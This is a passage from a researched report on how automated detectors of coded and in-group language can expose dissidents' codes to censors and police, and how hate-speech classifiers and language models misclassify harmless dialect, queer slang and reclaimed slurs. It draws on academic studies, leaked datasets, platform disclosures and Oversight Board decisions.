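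The benchmark is weaker evidence about political codes, because much of its coded language does not protect anyone. The most frequent item, which appears 102 times, replaces a common grammatical particle with the character for "drip" to sound cute. Many of the substitutions are also established internet slang that the models had probably seen in training, whereas a group of dissidents can invent a code that appears nowhere else. The researchers recognised that decoding could go against a writer's wishes. They chose public reviews as a relatively low-risk subject and did not try to identify the people who wrote them.

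Researchers have also applied similar methods to other harmless speech. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) used AI to find altered words in the captions of more than 200,000 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the channels' owners are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao then ran the text through two commercial detectors of sensitive content to infer why the creators had changed it. *Chinese Live-Streaming E-Commerce Morph Resolution* (2026) describes a system that decodes disguised words in sales broadcasts and explains each one. GPT-5 Mini has also reached an F1 score of 0.78 at recognising queer senses of words. These methods can therefore decode many kinds of speech, and their risks depend on who uses them.

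### Censorship in China

Chinese regulators have targeted obscure wording itself. On 11 October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign against distorted sounds, characters and meanings, invented jargon, and the misuse of veiled expressions. The notice, reproduced in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, gives the protection of minors as one of its reasons and concentrates on trending lists, front pages and recommended posts. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* lists homophones used as code among the targets. PEN International, a writers' association, objected in *New campaign to 'standardise' use of language signals further clampdown* (2024) that the campaign would extend censorship.

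Many users replied that the censors had created the problem. "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead," one wrote, in a comment translated by China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese posts. Within three days Weibo had started filtering replies to the news, and many of the comments disappeared. Censors running a campaign like this do not need to separate hateful codes from protective ones, so they could use a detector of any coded language, which is what the CodedLang prompt produces, without modifying it.

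In July 2022, Weibo announced action against homophones and altered characters that spread "harmful information" and said it would refine its model for identifying keywords, according to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. The announcement is evidence that Weibo was automating the detection of disguised wording, but the software may only have matched posts against a longer list of known spellings, without being able to recognise new codes.

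Individual deletions are hard to interpret for the same reason. WYSU's *Don't get 'river-crabbed!'* (2024), a radio commentary, describes a blogger who asked how to clean a flask. The Mandarin word for the flask sounds like the name of Xi Jinping, China's leader, and censors removed the question because they suspected it was really about getting rid of him. Whether this was exposure or misclassification depends on what the blogger meant. The commentary attributes the suspicion to censors and doesn't mention detection software.

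The best-documented example of a language model sorting political material comes from a leaked dataset. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes hundreds of gigabytes of data that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server linked to the technology company Baidu. Each article came with a prompt telling a language model to act as a meticulous annotator "for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. Military information, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024 and included official announcements and opinion pieces from independent accounts. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the number of items at 133,000.

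*Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) lists political satire among the subjects that the system looked for, along with corruption, Taiwan and labour disputes. Satire often leaves its criticism unstated, so a model would have to go beyond the literal text to find it. However, the model only has to give an article's category in the prompt that the China Media Project quotes, and neither account reports how often a model recognised satire. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset or that regulators had ordered it. The leak therefore shows an attempt to automate the sorting of open political speech, and suggests but does not prove an attempt to catch veiled criticism too.

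*The Party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, finds that AI now does much of the work of online censorship, but human reviewers still handle satire, coded speech and shifting political sensitivities. In a system sold by Baidu, software sorts posts into high-risk and ordinary queues, reviewers judge the difficult posts, and their decisions are used to train the model further.

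ASPI also examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. The most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about US$420 to US$840) a month. Besides judging posts, reviewers were expected to help improve the software by reporting its mistakes and pointing out new slang and coded political references. The terms they report work like seed terms for the censor. Once a person has deciphered a code, it can become a training example, and the software can then look for it in other posts. These findings rest partly on companies' descriptions of their own products, and ASPI warns in its chapter on the courts that vendors have reasons to exaggerate.

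Minority languages can offer some of the protection of a code when censors cannot read them. According to ASPI, China's large commercial language models are poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean because these languages have too few speakers in China to make the work profitable. The state is paying for the work instead. In 2023 the Ministry of Education established a laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, to develop language models for all four. The laboratory says it aims to build a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion that would analyse text, pictures, emoticons and videos, follow topics and issue early warnings. Its plans extend to countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

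ASPI documents the laboratory's aims and funding but not a working platform. The plans are for monitoring openly expressed opinion, but a model that could process Uyghur well enough for that would presumably also be better at interpreting its puns and allusions. Platforms use a cruder method. Attempts to write Tibetan script in livestream comments on Douyin and its rival Kuaishou often fail or trigger automated flags, according to the International Campaign for Tibet (2026), an advocacy group. A filter that flags the script itself does not need to interpret what the comment means.

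Other Chinese campaigns and tools target open speech. In September 2025 the regulator began a two-month drive against "pessimistic and negative sentiments", and a widely shared list of examples included complaints about bosses and family trauma (Global Voices, *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online*, 2025). The same month, live microphones caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, a result that a plain keyword filter could have produced.

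### Plans for monitoring abroad

There appears to be no documented case of an authority turning a hate-speech or dog-whistle detector on protest codes. The closest example is a proposal described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). The company banned a user, possibly in China, who had asked ChatGPT for help with project plans and promotional material for a social-media "probe". The user said the probe was for a government client and would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content.

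This shows how easily a tool with a defensible purpose can also cover minorities and political opinion. But it would have been built for both purposes from the start, and OpenAI's description does not mention hidden meanings. The user did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not verify that any government body had used the tool.

OpenAI banned other accounts with similar aims. According to its *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users whose prompts contained the vocabulary of China's public security system wanted a concept for software that would collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, download their videos and run large-scale semantic analysis. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an earlier operation that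 used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales pitches for a monitoring tool. The operators claimed to send Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West.

"Semantic analysis" could include decoding, but it could also mean sorting posts by topic. These cases show a demand for automated monitoring of critics, but not that anyone has decoded their private language. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, since a security service that had repurposed a detector would have little reason to announce it.

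### Police monitoring in the United States and Europe

American police have also searched protesters' posts for signs of danger. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a confidential bulletin that *The Intercept* obtained from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an intelligence-sharing office inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The center had combed social media for posts against AI data centres. In December 2025 it warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were likely to be interested in attacking such buildings, and it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and protest. The center acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack in the Philadelphia area.

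One of the posts the center cited expressed a wish to "burn down" data centres. Others included a Facebook meme and references to a movement against robots in the science-fiction novel *Dune*. The *Dune* references come closest to coded language, because readers of the novel would recognise the allusion. But the center was searching open speech, and Sledge and Biddle describe no software for decoding coded language. If the people who cited *Dune* were only joking, human analysts misclassified their posts.

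Federal agencies have bought or sought software for similar work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), a policy brief from an advocacy group, gives three examples:

- In March 2021 the US Postal Service used AI-enabled tools to follow discussion on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns and 5G masts. Many of the accounts leaned to the right.
- In 2025 ICE invited bids for AI that would classify social-media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative.
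- The same year, the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the social media of people with student visas.

All three concern open speech. A sentiment classifier might label the coded phrase "cute winter boots" cheerful, and it would have no reason to connect the phrase with immigration raids. The ICE and State Department examples are also a request and an announcement, so they do not show what the agencies went on to do. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Social Media* (2019) finds little evidence that such monitoring is effective at identifying people who pose a safety risk. Even if it is ineffective, it still exposes the people whose posts officials read.

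European governments have relied on other methods. The opinion article *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026) describes spyware on organisers' phones, the removal of protest apps, and cameras whose software scans French crowds for violence. In Spain, the police persuaded the code-hosting site GitHub to remove the app of Tsunami Democràtic, a Catalan protest movement that had committed to non-violence. Researchers later found that spyware had targeted at least 65 people connected with Catalan independence. None of these tools decodes public language, but spyware can make decoding unnecessary by giving the police access to private conversations in which organisers may speak plainly.

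### What automation adds to informants and keyword lists

Authorities could expose codes with informants, analysts and lists of banned words long before language models existed. The Virginia Fusion Center explained the boots posts to police without crediting any software. China's industry for monitoring public opinion took shape in 2008, a year after reports of slave labour at brick kilns caused an online outcry. According to the China Media Project, many firms employ thousands or even tens of thousands of people to meet the government's demands.

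Governments with such resources can do much of the work by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a campaign against critics of the Chinese government, after the company banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the campaign involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models. The operators also flooded social-media companies with bogus complaints about dissidents' accounts. They already knew whom they wanted to silence, so a tool that detects coded language would have helped them little.

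The objection is convincing for popular codes. CodedLang notes that a code spreads when it is funny or easy to recognise, and that it conceals less as it spreads. "Rice bunny" had to reach strangers to work as a campaign, so censors were bound to learn it, and software could have saved them a few days at most.

Those who think automation matters reply that it changes the cost, speed and reach of monitoring. The claim about cost has the least support. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's spending on public security. Human reviewers are still needed, and they are not expensive at the advertised salaries. The China Media Project cites a state television report that machines now do about 60% of data labelling, but that figure covers the labelling industry as a whole.

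AI speeds up the removal of known codes, but it is doubtful that it does the same for new ones. ASPI reports that AI can delete banned material within seconds. To recognise a new code, however, a model needs either examples of it or enough general knowledge to work it out. Law argues that repression makes examples scarce, because people who fear punishment censor themselves or speak in code. Censors then have less openly dissenting text for training, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". Posts from X or Facebook could fill some of the gap, but the codes on Weibo are often different, and studies that simulated the use of foreign data found that it did not make up for the bias in the training data.

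Law therefore advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the government cannot collect their codes as training data. By the same reasoning, a public dataset of decoded phrases such as CodedLang could help a censor, though its complaints about food would reveal little about politics.

The data problem is probably less serious for codes that follow a fixed rule, since GPT-5.4 detected nearly all of these once Firoozfar and colleagues gave it their list of concealment methods. Allusions are better protected, because no rule leads from the words to the meaning. Some protests contain no words. Law describes people who held up blank sheets of paper to oppose China's Covid restrictions.

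Automation could make the most difference by increasing how much investigators can read. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the threat lies in scope, scale and speed as well as in what a tool can infer from a single post, since human capacity used to limit how much investigators could examine. In CodedLang, 111 of the 184 coded expressions occurred only once. No police force would pay analysts to read 100,000 reviews in search of phrases that one person had used, but a language model can narrow them down to a number that one analyst could check. The same applies to a small group's private slang and, if the Minzu laboratory succeeds, to posts in languages that few censors can read. The lack of readers has protected these speakers as much as the difficulty of their codes has, and a cheap automated tool would remove that protection even if it made many mistakes.

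## Why harmless in-group speech is classified as hateful

Unlike exposure, misclassification can happen without a detector interpreting anything, because a harmless post only has to resemble the abusive posts in the detector's training data. Slang, dialect and reclaimed slurs are especially prone to this error, since outsiders often use the same words to insult or mock. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary hate-speech and toxicity classifiers, which score whole posts and do not look for hidden meanings. These classifiers also matter for discovering coded language, because one version of EarShot uses such a classifier as a filter.

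### Training posts in which a word is mostly abusive

A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled. Hateful posts are scarce in a random sample, so researchers often collect posts that contain known terms of abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. The first, from 2017, was collected using 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online database of hateful vocabulary. Crowd workers labelled 77% of its 24,783 tweets offensive, 6% hate speech and 17% neither.

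A word that a group uses affectionately can appear in training data mainly as an insult, which leaves the classifier with few examples of harmless use. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2018 research showing the same problem with identity terms, such as the names of groups. These terms become false signals of toxicity when too many of the training posts that contain them are abusive.

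A few prolific users can distort a dataset further. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which single authors accounted for 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones.

The way researchers search for posts only partly explains the misclassification. In the second collection of tweets that Sap and colleagues examined, more than half were not abusive, hateful or spam, yet the labels showed a similar racial pattern.

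### Annotators from outside the group

Many Black Americans use African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, in at least some situations. Sap and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in this dialect. In the first collection, the estimates correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second, they correlated with "abusive" at 0.35. The correlations with the labels for hate were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. The annotators therefore seem to have treated the dialect as rude much more often than as hateful.

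These correlations could arise without prejudice if tweets in the dialect really were more offensive. To test this, the researchers had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets again. Workers who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

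The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it doesn't show which ratings are right. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

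### Text without its speaker

Even well-informed annotators may need to know who wrote a post. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex to measure how much this matters for their 2024 paper, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They began with three million tweets by about 3,000 people whose profiles gave non-binary pronouns. From these they picked tweets that Detoxify, a popular toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic, but that used an LGBTQ+ slur in a way that might be harmless.

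Researchers turned 109 tweets into templates by replacing the slur in each with a blank, which they filled with each of eight terms, including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy". In one template, the tweet's author says that intergenerational friendships between members of the group that the term names are important.

Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the posts, with two assigned to each. They judged each post twice, first as if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then as if the author did not. They rated 15.5% of the posts harmful from an insider and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. The definition of harm explains some of this gap, because it counted attacks on a minority and pejorative slurs only when they came from outsiders. Still, a program that receives only the text must classify a post the same way whoever wrote it, so for most of these posts it will be wrong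 for either insiders or outsiders.

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers and three language models. The basic prompt for the language models defined harm and explained the terms "in-group" and "out-group", but it did not identify the author. GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful posts by in-group members, but only 18% of the in-group posts it flagged were harmful. Because few of the posts were harmful, these figures imply that it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones. The same calculation gives about 70% for Llama 2 and just under 40% for Mistral. The rates for ordinary queer speech would probably be lower, because every template came from a tweet that a toxicity classifier had scored as toxic.

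The researchers also separately analysed 464 posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, for example by calling its members "us". No model had an F1 score above 0.24 on these posts, even with extra guidance, and the researchers concluded that language models make poor use of such clues. Cohen reported in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from the researchers' university, that some models were right less than 24% of the time.

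However, F1 is not the same as accuracy, and it tends to fall when harmful posts are rare. The published recall figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. If so, GPT-3.5 flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this group, compared with about 80% in the whole dataset. The estimates for Llama 2 and Mistral are also lower for this group. The models may therefore have made some use of the clues, although wrongly flagging 60% of harmless posts is still too high for practical use.

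### Learning the word in place of the act

A classifier can do well on labels like these by learning which words tend to appear in offensive posts, without learning what the author is doing with the words, such as insulting someone, greeting a friend or recalling an insult. Dorn and colleagues measured how far the harm scores depended on which slur filled the blank. Under the basic prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but at most 5% in the annotators' judgements.

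Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of their two collections. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly gave each label to tweets in African American English and in "White-aligned" English (wording typical of white Americans). Each figure is a percentage of the tweets that annotators had not given that label.

| Collection | Label wrongly given | African American English | White-aligned English |
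|---|---|---|---|
| First | Offensive | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| First | Hate speech | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| First | Neither | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Second | Abusive | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Second | Hateful | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Second | None of the categories | 4.2 | 30.5 |

Both classifiers far too often labelled harmless African American English as offensive or abusive, and too often labelled offensive or abusive White-aligned English as harmless. They rarely mislabelled either dialect as hate speech. The effect on Black users would therefore depend heavily on whether a platform removes everything labelled offensive or only what is labelled hate speech.

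Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the first classifier matched the annotators' labels for 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. Annotators had probably labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that nearly always gave that label would usually agree with them. The false positive rates are also calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators had wrongly labelled some harmless tweets offensive, the true rate would be higher than 46.3%.

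The researchers then ran the first classifier on millions of other tweets. On average, it gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. Among people who had stated their race, the gap was smaller, at 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. This comparison assumes that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average, which the researchers did not test. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) also found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

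Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services also often treated group names such as "black" as signs of hate. During 2024, they sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API. In one test, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. Software had generated many of the texts in that dataset, so the rate on real posts could differ.

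The same reliance on words makes these tools miss covert hatred. In a larger sample of 7,800 texts from that dataset, Perspective API flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, many of which contained no slurs. A platform could reduce these misses by lowering the score at which it flags a post, but it would also flag more harmless posts.

### Tests of newer models

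In late 2025, toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, still gave text in African American English toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times as high as those for Standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high (Ghimire, 2025, *How AI Fails*). Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes from the apparently neutral threshold a platform applies to these scores.

Average scores can differ between dialects because people use them to write about different things. *Not Safe for All* (2026) avoids this problem by translating the same prompts into several dialects. It tests filters that screen requests to image generators, so the results concern unsafe content in general, not hate speech specifically. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. Compared with Standard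 American English, the rate was almost the same for Indian English and 7.5 percentage points lower for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic content when prompts were in dialect.

Large language models can acquire a bias against a dialect without any training on hate-speech labels. Developers often train them with reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English. The models also often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. The study did not test moderation, but a language model trained this way could show the same bias when judging whether posts are hateful.

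*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of how automated systems classify reclaimed slurs. It audited four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective API for comparison. The test used 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word used against gay people, or the b-word used against women, all from a corpus called IYKYK, which is separate from the study of extremist forums with the same name. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed uses.

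Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the systems agreed with the community's majority view. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and nearly all scored below zero on the n-word. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation were right more often, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

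As a group, systems built for moderation did no better than general-purpose models. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful. Its designers meant it for conversations between people and chatbots, so this result mainly shows what could happen if a platform used it to screen posts.

Adding definitions to the prompt improved the F1 scores of four systems and lowered those of two others. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average score for a policy violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it probably became slightly better at telling the two apart but missed more abuse. Chance and Chang, however, describe the drop as uniform and say it did not help the model to distinguish them.

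The models' explanations suggest that they had less information about Black speech than about LGBTQ speech. When the models classified the n-word as reclaimed, their explanations referred to "communities" and "empowerment" but did not name Black people unless the prompt stressed in-group use. Their explanations for the f-word mentioned LGBTQ people without that prompting.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The audit shows that the error persists in tools a platform might use. It cannot show how often the strongest current models make the error, because it tested GPT-4o and several small open models, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

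### SLAyiNG and harmless queer slang

Reclaimed slurs are only a small part of in-group speech. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues built a dataset of queer slang in general. They took 695 terms from Wiktionary and specialist glossaries and databases, then searched for them in Reddit posts, podcast transcripts and subtitles. Most of the 197,958 sentences they found were irrelevant, because words such as "mother" and "read" usually have their ordinary meanings.

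The researchers removed the irrelevant sentences by giving GPT-5 Mini each term, its queer definition and a sentence, and asking whether the definition applied. The model's F1 score was 0.78 on 6,591 sentences that the researchers had labelled themselves, so it could often tell a queer sense from an ordinary one when given the definition. The test did not measure whether the model could judge if a sentence was harmful. Performance also varied between terms, and in a preliminary test F1 was below 0.7 for about 23% of them.

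Researchers then labelled 5,973 of the sentences, mostly ones the model had accepted. They recorded whether the definition fitted, whether the sentence was harmful, and whether its writer seemed to belong to the group. One researcher labelled 5,748 sentences alone, and several labelled the rest together. They kept 3,405 harmless sentences covering more than 500 terms, and put 121 doubtful ones in a restricted subset.

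Thirty-three volunteers, most of whom used queer slang at least occasionally, checked a 12% sample of the dataset. Their agreement with the main annotator was 0.79 on meaning and 0.66 on harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on harm was lower partly because the sample was chosen to include many of the doubtful sentences. Even so, some of the 3,405 sentences labelled harmless may be more harmful than that label suggests.

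Veloso and colleagues ran the 3,405 harmless sentences through two classifiers and counted any toxicity score above 0.5 as a flag. The Dolma classifier, which helps decide which texts go into a large collection for training language models, flagged 7.81% of the sentences (about 266). ToxiGen's HateBERT, which is designed to recognise implicit hate speech, flagged 31.16% (about 1,061).

Sentences with reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, but sentences with some other terms scored just as high. These terms included "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", which come from drag slang with roots in African American and Latin American communities. Another was "cunty", a compliment in queer slang, which the classifiers may have confused with the misogynistic insult it derives from.

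These percentages are false positive rates, and they alone do not show whether the classifiers treat queer speech worse than other speech. HateBERT might also flag 31% of harmless sentences from mainstream Reddit forums, which would make it a poor classifier for everyone. To measure bias against queer speech, researchers would need a comparison set of mainstream sentences with the same topics, tone and amount of swearing. The differences between terms within SLAyiNG suggest that some communities fare worse than others, but those sentences are not matched either, so something other than the slang could explain the differences.

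A second test shows what a low false positive rate can cost. The researchers took 790 sentences from their annotation work, half of them harmful and half harmless, and tried four classifiers. Their precision and recall figures correspond to these counts:

| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught (of 395) | Harmless sentences flagged (of 395) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 116 | 25 |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 216 | 48 |
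| Detoxify | 217 | 53 |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 316 | 121 |

Dolma's classifier wrongly flagged the fewest harmless sentences, but it missed more than 70% of the harmful ones. HateBERT had the best F1 score, 0.76, but wrongly flagged more harmless sentences than any other classifier. A developer who chose a classifier by F1 would therefore pick the one most likely to penalise harmless queer slang.

### How the error could enter the search for dog whistles

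Sasse and colleagues cite the 2019 study of African American English when they warn that their system, EarShot, could disproportionately label minority speech as dog whistles. They do not explain how this would happen, but it could plausibly happen in PREDICT, the version that filters the retrieved posts before extracting keywords. They tried three hate-speech and toxicity classifiers as the filter, including ToxiGen's HateBERT.

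Suppose the seed is "identify as", which is on the list of known dog whistles for all three of EarShot's test collections. Many people who write it are describing their gender. For each of their posts, EarShot would retrieve the most similar one, probably also by someone describing their gender, perhaps with queer slang. If HateBERT flagged such posts at the rate it flagged SLAyiNG's sentences, about three in ten would pass through the filter. The keyword extractor could then return a word like "shade" as a candidate dog whistle.

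The three in ten posts that passed the filter would tend to be those with reclaimed slurs or other words that HateBERT associates with abuse, so the terms it misclassifies would be overrepresented in the filtered posts.

The search could pick up posts in African American English in a similar way. The list of dog whistles includes "gibsmedat" and "dindu nuffin", which racists use to mock the dialect. If the search matched posts partly on their wording, a post containing one of these terms could lead it to a genuine post in the dialect. A filter trained on labels like those in the two Twitter collections would then be more likely to keep the genuine post than the same remark in mainstream English.

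Both routes are inferences from separate studies. Neither Veloso and colleagues nor Sasse and colleagues ran harmless in-group posts through EarShot to see which words it would output. The best reported scores for PREDICT also came from filters other than HateBERT. RoBERTa R4, another hate-speech classifier, scored best on Reddit and Gab, and HateXplain BERT scored best on Twitter. SLAyiNG's tests included neither, so their error rates on queer slang are unknown.

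PREDICT's best version returned few enough candidates on Twitter that an informed reviewer could notice a queer slang term among them. If the reviewer did not recognise the term, the platform might add it to its list and flag everyone who used it, or use it as a seed for the next search, which would retrieve more posts from the same community.

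## What happens to flagged posts and how speakers respond

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses an AI model to predict whether a post is hate speech, and separate software to decide what to do about it. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, that software can delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. A post wrongly labelled as hate speech can therefore be removed or lose only part of its audience, and it may be unaffected if a reviewer corrects the mistake.

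### From a flag to a penalty

Until January 2025, Meta's software looked for hateful posts and removed them without waiting for a complaint. Meta has since told the Oversight Board, which reviews selected appeals against its decisions, that it now acts on reports from users and approved outside organisations. In countries in crisis, it may still remove posts based on automated detection alone. Meta also uses large language models to recheck posts that its systems have flagged for removal. These details come from the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026).

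Reporting a post does not guarantee that a person will read it. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have replaced half of all requests for human review. For some types of content, Meta expects AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks by the end of 2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that people will remain at the centre of the process, writing the policies and training and evaluating the AI systems.

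The clearest documented case of software acting alone dates from late 2023, when an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show damage and casualties from an Israeli strike at or near Gaza City's al-Shifa Hospital. Automated tools removed it and then rejected the user's appeal, without any human review, according to The Verge Today (2023). Meta restored the video behind a warning screen after the Oversight Board took up the case. The footage showed dead and injured people, so the case is evidence about how appeals work, not about hate-speech classifiers.

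Software can also reduce a post's reach, and its author may never notice. *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), a report for the Palestinian digital rights organisation 7amleh, describes how Meta lowered the threshold at which its systems stop recommending posts that might break the rules in October 2023. Cristiano found 58 apparent cases of hidden restrictions, 56 of them after 7 October 2023. Much of the evidence is that accounts with many followers got few views, which could have other causes.

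Removals can also count towards penalties on the whole account. On Facebook, the first "strike" usually brings a warning, and two to six strikes restrict particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting or commenting for a day, the eighth for three days and the ninth for a week. From the tenth onwards, each strike brings a 30-day block. Someone whose everyday vocabulary includes a word on Meta's list of slurs could accumulate strikes without attacking anyone.

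Meta can also disable an account outright. In June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld a permanent ban on an Instagram user who had posted threats against a journalist, but criticised Meta's rules as unclear about when violations lead to strikes and when they lead to an immediate ban, according to Particle's *Oversight Board Upholds Instagram Ban and Calls Out Failures* (2026).

### Reclaimed slurs before the Oversight Board

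Four Oversight Board decisions, covering eight posts, show how Meta handles slurs that are reclaimed or used affectionately or historically. In all four cases, the rule was that Meta removes content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs", but allows slurs "used self-referentially or in an empowering way" when the speaker's intention is clear. The words are open slurs, not coded language, so the cases are evidence about ordinary hate-speech moderation.

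The fullest account is in the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted a carousel, a set of pictures under one caption. Each picture showed an Arabic insult for effeminate men, such as *zamel*, *foufou* or *tante*. The caption explained that the user wanted to reclaim the power of these words and did not condone their use as insults. Five moderators then reviewed the post in turn:

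1. The first, responding to a report of nudity or sexual activity, left it up.
2. The second, responding to a report of sexual solicitation, removed it as hate speech.
3. The user appealed, and the third restored it.
4. Another user reported it as hate speech, and the fourth removed it again.
5. The user appealed a second time, and the fifth upheld the removal.

All five reviewers were fluent in Arabic, so neither a classifier nor ignorance of the language explains the error. Meta could not explain it because its reviewers do not record their reasons. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that this route is much less likely to help people who post in languages other than English or have few followers in the United States.

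Meta later took *zamel* off its general Arabic list of slurs but kept it on the list for the Maghreb. The Board also asked Meta to translate its English-only guidance for reviewers into Arabic. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* lists that recommendation under "no further action".

The user told the Board that homophobic trolls were mass-reporting the account's posts. Meta's greater reliance on user reports since 2025 could reduce mistakes that begin with software, but hostile groups can still misuse reports in this way. Cristiano describes an Israeli activist whose opponents shared his profile and urged others to report it, which apparently led to his suspension.

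The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (April 2025) concerns a queer and trans performer who posted a video of a drag show on Instagram in May 2024, with a caption that used "faggy martyr" as a self-description. Meta removed the post because the first word is a form of a slur on its list. The performer appealed, explaining that the word was a source of pride and that the post helped to bring in bookings. When the Board raised the case, Meta agreed that the use was positive and self-referential, and acknowledged its error (Meta, *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, 2025).

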